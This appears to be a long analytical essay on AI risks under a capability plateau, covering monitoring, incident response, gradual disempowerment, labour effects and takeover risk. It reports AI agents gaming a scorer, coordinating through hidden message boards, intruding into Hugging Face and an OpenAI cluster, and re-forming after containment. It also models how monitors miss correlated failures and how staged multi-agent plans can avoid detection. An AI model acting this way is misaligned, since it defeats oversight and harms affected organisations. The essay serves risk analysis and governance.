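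The best available model, which is the natural choice of monitor, may also be the model that needs monitoring. METR had to do something like this when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, puts Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5% in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The search missed several cases of tampering, including some by the agent that had started the message board. METR thinks this was mostly because the tampering was complex and happened in the background.

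Shared blind spots also change the meaning of d. A monitor with a 90% catch rate might have a 90% chance of catching any given bad run, whatever its kind, or it might always catch nine kinds and never the tenth. In the second case, if the ten kinds are equally common, the monitor misses the same kind of bad run 100 times a day for as long as it stays in use, and running more copies of it does not help. Tomašev and colleagues recommend four layers of defence (market rules, safeguards in each agent, monitoring and regulation), but say the layers are sufficient only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

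Monitoring may also depend on models continuing to write reasoning that people can follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) warns that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that may not last, and that messages between agents could drift into forms people can't read. A plateau would make it easier to keep these properties, because developers would have fewer reasons to redesign their models. But price competition could still tempt them to replace readable reasoning with something shorter and cheaper.

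### Incident reporting

Chan and colleagues want people, and agents that deal with other agents, to be able to report incidents. To be useful to other operators, a report needs to give the model version, the permissions, the active safeguards and the order of events. It should also give the total number of runs, so that operators can work out how often the problem occurs. AISI, for example, reported ten bad runs out of 122. Operators could not calculate a rate from ten reports about a service with an unknown number of users.

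Reports can fail to reach the people who need them even within one company. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents working on ExploitGym. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents used a service as a message board so heavily that it went down. The leaders who handled the outage still did not understand that agents had been communicating through the service. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

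Outside investigators can help, but OpenAI controlled much of what they could do. It chose the dates, agreed on a list of seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it took no payment and that, with stated exceptions, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions. A LessWrong commenter on the post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after accidents.

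The commenter's complaint is partly fair, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine both questions, work that could take weeks or months. If capabilities level off, even a late answer would be useful, because the same model could still be running in millions of places.

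### Recall and shutdown

To stop a faulty group of agents, an operator has to know which instances belong to it and be able to halt them together. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI, which runs far more, is still developing tools to stop evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. A provider could stop its customers' faulty agents together by withdrawing the model version they run on and returning customers to an older one. If capabilities level off, the older version would be almost as good, so customers would lose less from a recall than they do when each model is much better than the last.

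Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers that cut the connections between systems, which he expects to stop the problem. A system that resists would adapt, so people would have to authorise increasingly drastic measures, from isolating it to shutting down networks and finally power.

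The July incident fits neither category well. METR found that agents were mostly trying to deceive a scorer and seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, which makes it look like an accident. But on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and began closing the routes the agents had used. The rebuilding cleared the message board, and within three days new agents had set up another. OpenAI had trained their model while agents were using the earlier board, and it found that training had rewarded such improvised communication. Restarting the agents could not remove the habit, because every copy shared it. Gruetzemacher himself warns that the problem returns if containment is lifted before the threat is removed. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the model itself.

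Switching off a system can also do harm if people depend on it. Suppose an alarm is real with probability q, a real incident would cost H if it continued, and a pause costs S. Pausing is worthwhile when q × H > S. If H is $100 million and a pause costs $1 million, the operator should pause whenever the alarm is more than 1% likely to be real. If customers come to depend on the agents and a pause costs $50 million, the operator should wait until the alarm is more than 50% likely to be real, and any damage continues while it investigates. In June, the on-call staff at OpenAI let an internal test keep running. A company whose hospitals or shops would stop working would presumably find it harder to pause its agents.

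Gruetzemacher discusses this problem only for catastrophes, where shutting down power could endanger people on life support. He argues for preparing society to withstand such measures, for example with secure food and medicine supplies, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown that people can survive. The same reasoning applies to a single hospital, where a tested way of working without the agents makes S smaller, so staff can justify stopping them on weaker evidence. Being able to stop only the agents doing one task also helps.

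### Agents on open-weight models

Much of this assumes that a company runs the model for its customers. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave out the identifier, the logs and the monitor, and ignore a recall. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes how control weakens as agents leave their own organisation. A company can set rules for all its agents, and companies that share a marketplace can agree on common ones. On the open internet, agents deal with unknown parties, no common authority governs them all, and a company has to rely on public infrastructure that it does not control.

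The people and services that an agent deals with still have some power over it. Chan and colleagues suggest that these people and services could avoid agents that lack certain safeguards, much as web browsers warn users about insecure sites. But an agent that gets turned away can pretend to be a person. Websites would then have to ask people to prove that they are human, which would take away some privacy even from those who never use an agent. These checks would also shut out anyone who cannot get the necessary credential, as well as hobbyists who run harmless agents at home.

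A service can protect itself without knowing who is attacking it, and this was the main reason the damage in July was limited. Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover them. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's case did not need to know that an agent had written it. Both defences would have worked equally well against an open-weight model. But they protected only the intended victim. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

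AISI also warns that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Many public software projects rely on a few volunteers. If agents sent such a project 1,000 malicious contributions a day and its volunteers recognised 99% of them, the volunteers would still accept ten a day.

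## Structural risks without superintelligence

The damage in July 2026 stayed limited partly because defenders could find an intruder and shut it out. Other harm from mass deployment would involve no intruder or malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that people who think only about misuse and accidents tend to see just the last step before a harm. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. They proposed also asking how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. A risk has a structural cause if it would stay about the same even if any one person had acted differently.

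One historical example is the First World War. European armies relied on railways with interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended, but on one prominent account this constraint helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

An invented case shows how AI could have a similar effect. A hundred accounting firms hire trainees, who do routine work for five years and then become senior accountants. At first, the trainees' work covers their wages and supervision. Then AI takes over most of the routine work, and each trainee costs a firm $200,000 more than they bring in. A senior accountant is worth $300,000 more than their pay to whichever firm employs them, but half of all trainees change firms once they qualify. A firm that trains someone therefore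 spends $200,000 for an expected gain of $150,000, so firms stop hiring trainees, even though together they would have gained $100,000 from each one. Some years later, they are all short of senior accountants.

Everyone in this story behaved reasonably, and the AI did the accounts correctly. A firm that kept training people out of public spirit would lose $50,000 per trainee and barely reduce the shortage. But if all the firms paid into a fund that gave them $60,000 for each person they trained, training would be profitable again.

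### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this reasoning much further, arguing that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Their argument starts by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, institutions will need people less. Deliberate steering will weaken too, since a strike achieves little when software can replace the strikers. Firms and states that keep people in these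 jobs anyway will lose to competitors that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already have bad incentives, which AI would follow more effectively than people do. Institutions also influence one another. For example, a company that grows rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence decisions at all, and might even struggle to survive. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

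The full argument assumes that AI keeps improving until it outcompetes people at almost everything. If capabilities level off before then, only some of the argument's premises would hold.

### Which premises survive a plateau

The premise that institutions serve people partly because they need those people is a claim about history, so it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They also point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. This is reasonable evidence, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can outlast some of the needs that helped create them.

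Capability matters most for the premise that AI reduces the need for people. Suppose that making a product takes 100 equally long tasks, all of them necessary. If AI does 50 of them at almost no cost, each worker can produce twice as much. If it does 90, each worker can produce ten times as much, but output is still zero if nobody does the last ten. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified forecast in which wages similarly rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If capabilities leveled off early enough, wages would have risen without collapsing.

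This protects workers as a group better than it protects each of them. If AI does 90 of the 100 tasks and customers buy only twice as much, the company needs a fifth as many workers. Those who remain can still stop production, so they may have more bargaining power than before, while the others have lost theirs.

Governments could stop needing people for surveillance much sooner than for arrests. In a country of 50 million, a government would need over 500,000 officials to spend five minutes a day reading each person's messages. At one cent per person a day, software could do it for $500,000 a day. Sorting messages for signs of dissent does not require superhuman AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, warns of a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning AI officials who would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government sent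 them after its opponents. The people making arrests could still refuse, but the government would no longer need many of the others who might have objected.

Whether competition rewards firms for handing more decisions to AI depends on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose an AI agent makes a wrong decision 1% of the time, each wrong decision costs $1,000, and having a person check every decision costs $4 each and catches every mistake. Without the check, mistakes cost an average of $10 per decision. A firm that pays for its own mistakes will keep the check. If customers or the public bear 90% of the cost, dropping the check saves the firm $3 per decision and costs everyone else $9. Firms that keep the check will then have higher costs than rivals that drop it.

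Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a real case of this pressure. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed someone even though it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brakes off because they feared that overly sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. A more capable vision system would not have removed either incentive. So this premise holds for moderately capable AI, but mainly where the law lets firms shift the harm from their errors onto others.

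The claims about bad incentives and about institutions influencing one another also hold if AI is only moderately capable. Social media companies already profit from holding people's attention, and present-day AI can help them do it. The conclusion that people would lose influence permanently, however, depends on AI replacing most human work, because until then people can withhold their labour and taxes. If capabilities level off, the more realistic danger is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain fairly well off but have less say over the economy, culture and government.

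In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they name ten "grand challenges" that would result, including AI takeover, new weapons, the concentration of power and the governance of space. A plateau would remove most of the time pressure and make a race for resources in space much less likely. Concentrated power, damage to public knowledge and competitive pressure would remain, since they depend largely on how people use AI. The question of whether AI systems deserve moral consideration would remain too. If today's models deserve any, running billions of instances would make the question more important.

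### Dependence and lost skills

Losing a skill to a machine is often harmless, as when most people do long division badly because they have calculators. The loss becomes a problem when somebody still needs the skill, either because the machine is unavailable or because its work needs checking. Doctors can learn to cross-check a diagnostic system, for example, but only if they can make the diagnosis themselves.

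Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for a way people could lose skills before AI can replace them. If students and employers expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the skills it requires. That leaves fewer skilled people, which makes automation more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues infer this effect from incentives and do not measure it.

A plateau could do more harm than continued progress to accounting firms that stopped training people. If AI kept improving, they might never need senior accountants again. If it levelled off below the standard of senior accountants, the firms would still need them but would have trained too few. Because nobody announces the start of a plateau, many students would still be choosing careers in its second year on the assumption that a much better model was coming.

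The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 100,000 members, 3% of whom leave each year, and the number of new entrants falls from 3,000 a year to 1,500. It still has about 87,000 members after ten years and 77,000 after twenty. In the first decade, most of the missing people are juniors, so clients who deal with senior staff may notice nothing. Once they notice, training replacements takes years.

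Some dependence on AI comes from other people's choices. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system. If landlords, employers and public offices all communicate through AI agents, people who prefer not to use one may have to wait longer or miss opportunities. Each organisation that closes its telephone line saves money and inconveniences only a few people, but together these closures may leave people without an agent no line to call.

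### Entry-level work

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work language models could do, and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with June 2026.

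Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where they use it mainly as an aid.

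The same data show no sign of mass job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that also found no clear link between AI and overall employment.

Other researchers doubt that AI caused the gap. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work is the cause. OPB also describes an analysis in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. One possible reason is that juniors are harder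 to train remotely, a finding that *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes to Emanuel and colleagues.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a different objection, that AI is probably not the main cause of rising unemployment among young people. Over three years, unemployment has risen both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This is a good argument about unemployment in general but a weaker one about the exposed occupations. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which used a US household survey, found that the decline in those occupations was among young workers without a degree, while the number of graduates there rose.

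Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they account for remote work, and that it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of it opened before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

A 19% gap in some occupations can also coexist with a fairly ordinary unemployment rate, because people who can't get one job often take another. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that unemployment among recent US graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, but underemployment, which usually means working in a job that doesn't require a degree, was 42%. However, while employers planned in the autumn to hire 2.4% fewer people from the class of 2026, by spring they planned to hire 5.6% more.

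AI probably accounts for part of the gap, though nobody has shown how much. If it does, the gap could keep growing after a plateau, because employers would still be finding out which junior tasks the existing models can do. But a plateau would limit how far the effect could spread to more senior workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and complements the knowledge they gain from experience. If that is right, experienced workers would stay in demand after a plateau, but young people would find it harder to gain experience.

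### Who gains power when models are cheap

One prediction is that a plateau would spread power. As rivals and open-weight developers caught up, leading developers would lose the advantage that let them charge more, and the price of using a model would fall towards the cost of running it. A small company could use the same model as a large bank and change suppliers if its provider raised prices.

The opposite prediction is that profits would move to whatever remained scarce. Suppose a leading developer sells a billion tasks a year for $10 each and pays $1 per task for computing. It keeps $9 billion, and the data centre owners receive $1 billion. After rivals catch up, the price falls to $1.10 and customers buy 30 billion tasks. The developers together keep $3 billion, while the data centre owners receive $30 billion. How much of that is profit depends on how easily others can build data centres.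 If land, chips or electricity are hard to get, the existing owners could make large profits.

Computing power also matters because it limits how much work an organisation's agents can do. A town council and a multinational company might use the same model, but the council may be able to afford 100 instances and the company ten million. During rapid progress, a small organisation with a better model can sometimes outdo a larger one. Once capabilities level off, everyone has roughly the same model, so the number of instances matters more. Barak imagines a slowdown in building data centres, after which providers reserve scarce computing power for their most profitable customers and the "compute rich" pull away from the "compute poor".

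Companies that already reach customers through phones, office software or search have another advantage, because many people will use the assistant that comes with their phone even if an equally good one is free. That assistant may determine which shop, news source or doctor they see first. Barak also notes that if developers paused new models but kept deploying old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended, and a pause could entrench the leading companies.

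Both predictions are therefore partly right. A plateau would probably weaken companies whose only advantage is a better model and strengthen those that own data centres or control access to users. Open-weight models would limit how badly the latter could treat their customers, but only if customers could move their records and agents elsewhere. The best test would be market data from a real plateau, which do not exist yet.

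Political power could also become more concentrated. Barak points out that legislatures and courts have been slower to adopt AI than the executive branch, which they are supposed to restrain. He wants them, the press and the public to have strong models too, so they can check the government. A plateau would help because the executive's tools would stop improving while everyone else caught up. Barak is less worried that a small elite could keep all the wealth for decades in a working democracy, since voters in economic pain would force a response. This is plausible, but it depends on the same elections and courts that he thinks AI could weaken.

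### Trust in information

Models can already persuade people about as well as skilled humans, and often better. If capabilities level off, models would keep that ability while fake material became cheaper to produce, and the quantity alone could do damage. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 genuine videos and ten fakes. Its staff accept all the genuine ones and catch 90% of the fakes, so one accepted video in 1,001 is fake. If the number of fakes rises to 10,000 and they are no more convincing, half of the accepted videos are fake.

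A careful editor would then stop using videos from strangers. That is sensible for the newsroom, but someone who films a real crime may not be able to get anyone to look at the footage. Guilty people could also dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Editors could rely more on known sources and on cameras that digitally sign their recordings. This would protect readers but also give established outlets and equipment makers more influence over what counts as evidence.

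Kulveit and colleagues suggest that societies develop "cultural antibodies" against new dangers, as people gradually did against spam and crude propaganda. A plateau would help because the tricks would change more slowly. Fraudsters would still look for new ways to use the same tools, though.

AI could also change which ideas spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that later models from other companies could show the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They accept that the harm was small, but the case shows that a pattern can spread partly because models reproduce it easily. This could continue after capabilities level off, as long as developers keep retraining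 models on new internet text.

### Whether institutions would adapt

The most persuasive reply to all this is that slow change gives people time to respond. Earlier technologies also destroyed jobs and disrupted politics, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment continued and real wages rose. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society in their account slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people who lost out have formed movements and changed laws, and Jedlička sees no reason to assume they would stop.

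This criticism is stronger on a plateau than during rapid progress, because people would still be needed and so would keep their bargaining power. They would also have longer to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted only 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

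But having time to respond does not guarantee that governments will. Barak contrasts their fast reaction to COVID-19 with their slow reaction to climate change, and worries that AI may be more like climate change, with harms that are spread out, gradual and politically disputed. The harm to the would-be trainees in the accounting example fits that description well. They were never fired, so they may not know that others share their complaint.

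Adaptation can also come too late for the people who needed it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines why job losses show up before job creation, comparing existing and new firms across 84 industries between 1978 and 1998. If AI also eliminates jobs before it creates them, someone who is 23 when a plateau begins may get little from jobs that appear fifteen years later, even if the economy as a whole recovers.

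Some remedies could make people newly dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state supported most people with money from taxing AI, it would have power over them while no longer needing their taxes. This is a serious objection to redistribution in a world without human work. If AI capabilities level off, however, most people would probably still earn wages, so paying for retraining or topping up low incomes would carry much less of this risk.

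On balance, a plateau makes permanent disempowerment unlikely, because adaptation would have to keep failing for a long time while people could still resist. It gives much less assurance that a generation won't miss out on careers, or that a government won't acquire a cheap surveillance system before the courts react.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking people's influence through measures such as the share of national income that goes to labour, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These would show how much is changing, but not whether institutions are adapting well. Labour's share, for example, could fall slightly while most people's lives improved. Problems that persist after people have noticed them and tried to fix them would be better evidence that adaptation is failing.

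| Area | Sign of strain | Sign that adaptation is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Fewer people enter a profession | Experienced workers become scarce and expensive, but employers still don't train new ones |
| Entry-level work | Young people find fewer jobs in exposed occupations | The same people still earn less ten years later, despite retraining |
| Power | A few companies run most instances | Customers are unhappy and equally good models exist, but hardly anyone can switch |
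| Government | Officials use AI to make more decisions | People win appeals or elections, and the system goes on as before |
| Information | Fakes become common | Authenticated recordings no longer persuade courts or voters |

Signs of failure come late, particularly for skills, where a profession can take in half its usual number of entrants for ten years and shrink by only 13%. Governments would therefore have to act on some signs of strain before they could be sure that the market would not correct them. Unneeded training places waste some money but can be cut within a year or two, while replacing a missing generation of senior staff takes much longer.

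## How much takeover risk remains during and after a plateau

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI system trying to gain power. In a takeover, the older fear in AI safety, AI systems with their own goals gain control over humanity against its will. In the classic accounts, a single system becomes so much better at planning than people that it can hide its goals, anticipate attempts to stop it, and act only when it is almost sure to win. It usually gains this ability through an intelligence explosion, in which each AI builds a better successor faster than the one before. The blogger Noah Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on such an event, and that he has come to doubt this is the right discussion to have.

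If the best models stop improving before they can outplan humanity, no system could take over by cleverness alone. People also have time to learn how the models fail, so a fault is much less likely to surprise them in a model's fifth year than in its first month. These are good reasons to give takeover less weight while a plateau lasts, unless a very large number of moderately capable systems can do what one brilliant system could. They are much weaker reasons once the plateau ends.

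### Solving more problems and solving harder ones

If a single try at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent tries produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as with repeated break-in attempts. When p is 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance of success and a thousand make it nearly certain. When p is one in a billion, a thousand tries give only a one-in-a-million chance, and reaching 63% takes about a billion tries. If the solution depends on an idea that the model never produces, p is zero and more tries don't help.

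Running more copies of an AI system mainly speeds up work on problems it can already solve. It also brings some harder problems within reach, but only if someone can pick out the one good answer from many bad ones. That is easy when the answer is a mathematical proof that a program can check, but much harder when choosing among a million plans to deceive a government, because nobody knows which plans would work until someone tries them.

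The formula also assumes that agents work alone. Agents that share their discoveries might do better, since one agent's partial success can save the others from starting over. They might also do worse, if they distract one another or all adopt the same bad idea.

### What happens when more agents work together

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, argued in October 2026 that parallel agents are useful for speed but add much less to intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. Under a power law, doubling the output takes four times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. Under sub-logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

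How much a billion agents outperform one depends heavily on whether each tenfold increase in their number helps as much as the last. A billion is nine tenfold increases from one, so if each adds five points to a test score, a billion agents score 45 points more than a single agent. If the first increase adds five points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain stays below ten points however many agents there are.

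Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or sub-logarithmic returns on hard problems. In his figures for OpenAI, a 124-fold increase in tokens per researcher came with only a 1.6-fold increase in the number of experiments each researcher ran. This fits a power law with an exponent of about 0.1, though the number of experiments is a crude measure of research, and OpenAI may have spent many of the tokens on other work.

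Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit his account. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more brought much smaller gains. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty when every group had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer.

The most famous success of a large group of agents is weaker evidence for the value of large groups than it appears. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a well-known problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in an 88-hour run. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are so expensive. He gave less than 10% of the credit to using many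 agents and most of it to the unreleased model itself.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found larger benefits. It compared agents that shared a directory and had no fixed roles with agents that worked alone. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, a team did as well as four times as many separate agents, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. A team could also reliably solve one task that no agent solved alone. In another test, four communicating agents shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

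These results conflict less than they seem to. A team that performs as well as four times as many separate agents is much more efficient, but if a tenfold increase in separate agents adds only five points, a fourfold increase adds three. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents still solved only 8% of the public ARC-AGI-3 tasks. The more serious challenge to Naam is that only a team could solve one of the tasks, and that the advantage of teams grows with their size. Park and colleagues also found that separate agents may do better when computing is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. A takeover would offer few clear measures of progress, although some of the hacking involved would.

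Naam acknowledges that he has less data than he would like, and his comparison at a billion agents extrapolates curves from far smaller experiments. Most of today's models have also had little practice collaborating. Epoch AI's *why future ai agents will be trained to work together* predicts that this will change, partly because agents that edit the same files at once interfere with one another's work. *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, suggests that copies of one model should collaborate better than people, since all of them can receive any extra training and each can understand what the others write. A commenter replied that nobody can simply merge a million separately trained copies, and that the commenter sometimes couldn't understand their own code the morning after writing it.

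If Tomašev and colleagues are right, groups of agents could keep improving through a plateau. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large organisations of people. The other routes are bigger models, new methods, and AI that improves itself. Because the routes are separate, a block on one would not necessarily block the rest. But the collectives in the report start from human-level AI, and the report treats the size of the obstacles as an open research question. It therefore gives reason to take the possibility seriously without showing that a billion moderately capable agents would reach superintelligence.

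The supply of agents is easier to predict. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, through better chips and more efficient software. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the limits that caused the plateau also ended the gains in software, better chips alone would cut the cost by a factor of about 1.5 a year, or 58 over ten years. The difference between 58 times and a million times as many agents for the same money matters a great deal for fraud but, by Naam's curves, much less for problems that one agent can't solve.

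### Many agents acting in the world

A takeover might not require solving any very hard problem. Breaking into 100,000 poorly defended companies is 100,000 fairly ordinary jobs. Twice as many agents get twice as much done only when the jobs are independent, as these are. Naam's evidence gives reason to doubt that a large number of today's models would invent a new kind of weapon, but it doesn't rule out their doing a great deal of ordinary damage at once.

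However, acting in the world carries a risk that solving puzzles doesn't, because people notice failures. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding each time it tries a step. With one try per step, the plan succeeds about once in a million times. If ten copies try each step and only one has to succeed, the plan's chance of success rises to 98%, so more copies seem to make up for limited ability.

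But suppose each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting somebody who stops the whole plan. Ten copies that all try each step at the same time now succeed about once in 29,000 times. A single agent that retries after each failure, and moves on as soon as a step works, succeeds about 15% of the time. Under these assumptions, using more agents at once makes the plan much less likely to work. Extra agents help most with work they can rehearse in private, such as looking for a flaw in their own copy of a program, and least when the victim could notice every failure.

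The people watching may still not react, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Agents could also avoid much of this problem if people had already given them the access they needed. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, calls this danger "supernumerosity", a term it takes from Bales and colleagues. In its scenario, millions of human-level AIs already control large parts of the economy and weapons systems, and a conflict between them and humanity ends in destruction.

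This is the most plausible way for many agents to make up for the limited capability of each one, but it depends on a decision that people make and requires the agents to act together. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* claims that a "distributed superintelligence" already exists, because models and agents that spread and coordinate can together do things that no single model can. But a group can have great combined abilities without a common aim, as the world economy does when it produces things that no person could make alone. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) adds that groups can become more stupid as well as more intelligent, and argues that enthusiasts for collective AI neglect this.

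If most agents run on one model, though, a shared training fault could give every copy the same aim. The obvious protection is to have many different models. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) wants AI developers to check their models with one another's, and he regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. He says he would change his mind if he believed that one model alone could pose a serious risk of extinction. A plateau makes that less likely, which strengthens his case. However, competing models are useful checks only if they don't share the fault and don't join a takeover. Different companies' models make correlated errors, which is a reason for caution about whether they would avoid the same fault, and there is very little evidence about whether they would join in.

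### The level at which progress stops

The remaining takeover risk depends on how capable the models are when they stop improving. If they stopped at the level of 2025, when agents lost track of long tasks, a takeover through sheer numbers of agents would be very hard to imagine. It would be much easier to imagine if every agent could do the work of a good engineer, lawyer or officer, because people would have reason to hand over many more important jobs.

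AI capabilities were already fairly high in late 2026. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Anthropic's newest model as "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, and the model was still much worse than people at some parts of many tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as low. It also judged the model far from able to replace the company's own researchers and engineers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the risk rating, which applies to the deployment conditions Anthropic planned for. Those may be very different from the conditions of a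 billion agents with permissions accumulated over ten years.

Fast groups of agents could also raise the capability level itself, because AI research is one of the jobs that agents can do. Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, estimated λ for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents at between 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use λ to measure how well workers divide up work. It is 1 if doubling the workers doubles their speed, and lower if they get in one another's way. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many agents would work about 63 times as fast. If they used that speed to find a better training method, the next model would be more capable and the plateau would end.

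Agents would not always be able to use that speed, because experiments still take time. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress is also limited by how much research effort people can use at once, not only by how much they have. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop in which AI improves AI was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Two months later, METR published a study of Anthropic, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though Anthropic redacted part of the evidence. This finding does not refute Naam, since progress can double in speed without sustaining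 itself, but it makes any confident forecast of a low ceiling look unwise.

A long plateau would mostly settle this argument. If developers used millions of AI systems as researchers for five years and the models barely improved, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would evidently be too weak with the methods they had. An AI or human researcher could still find a new method later.

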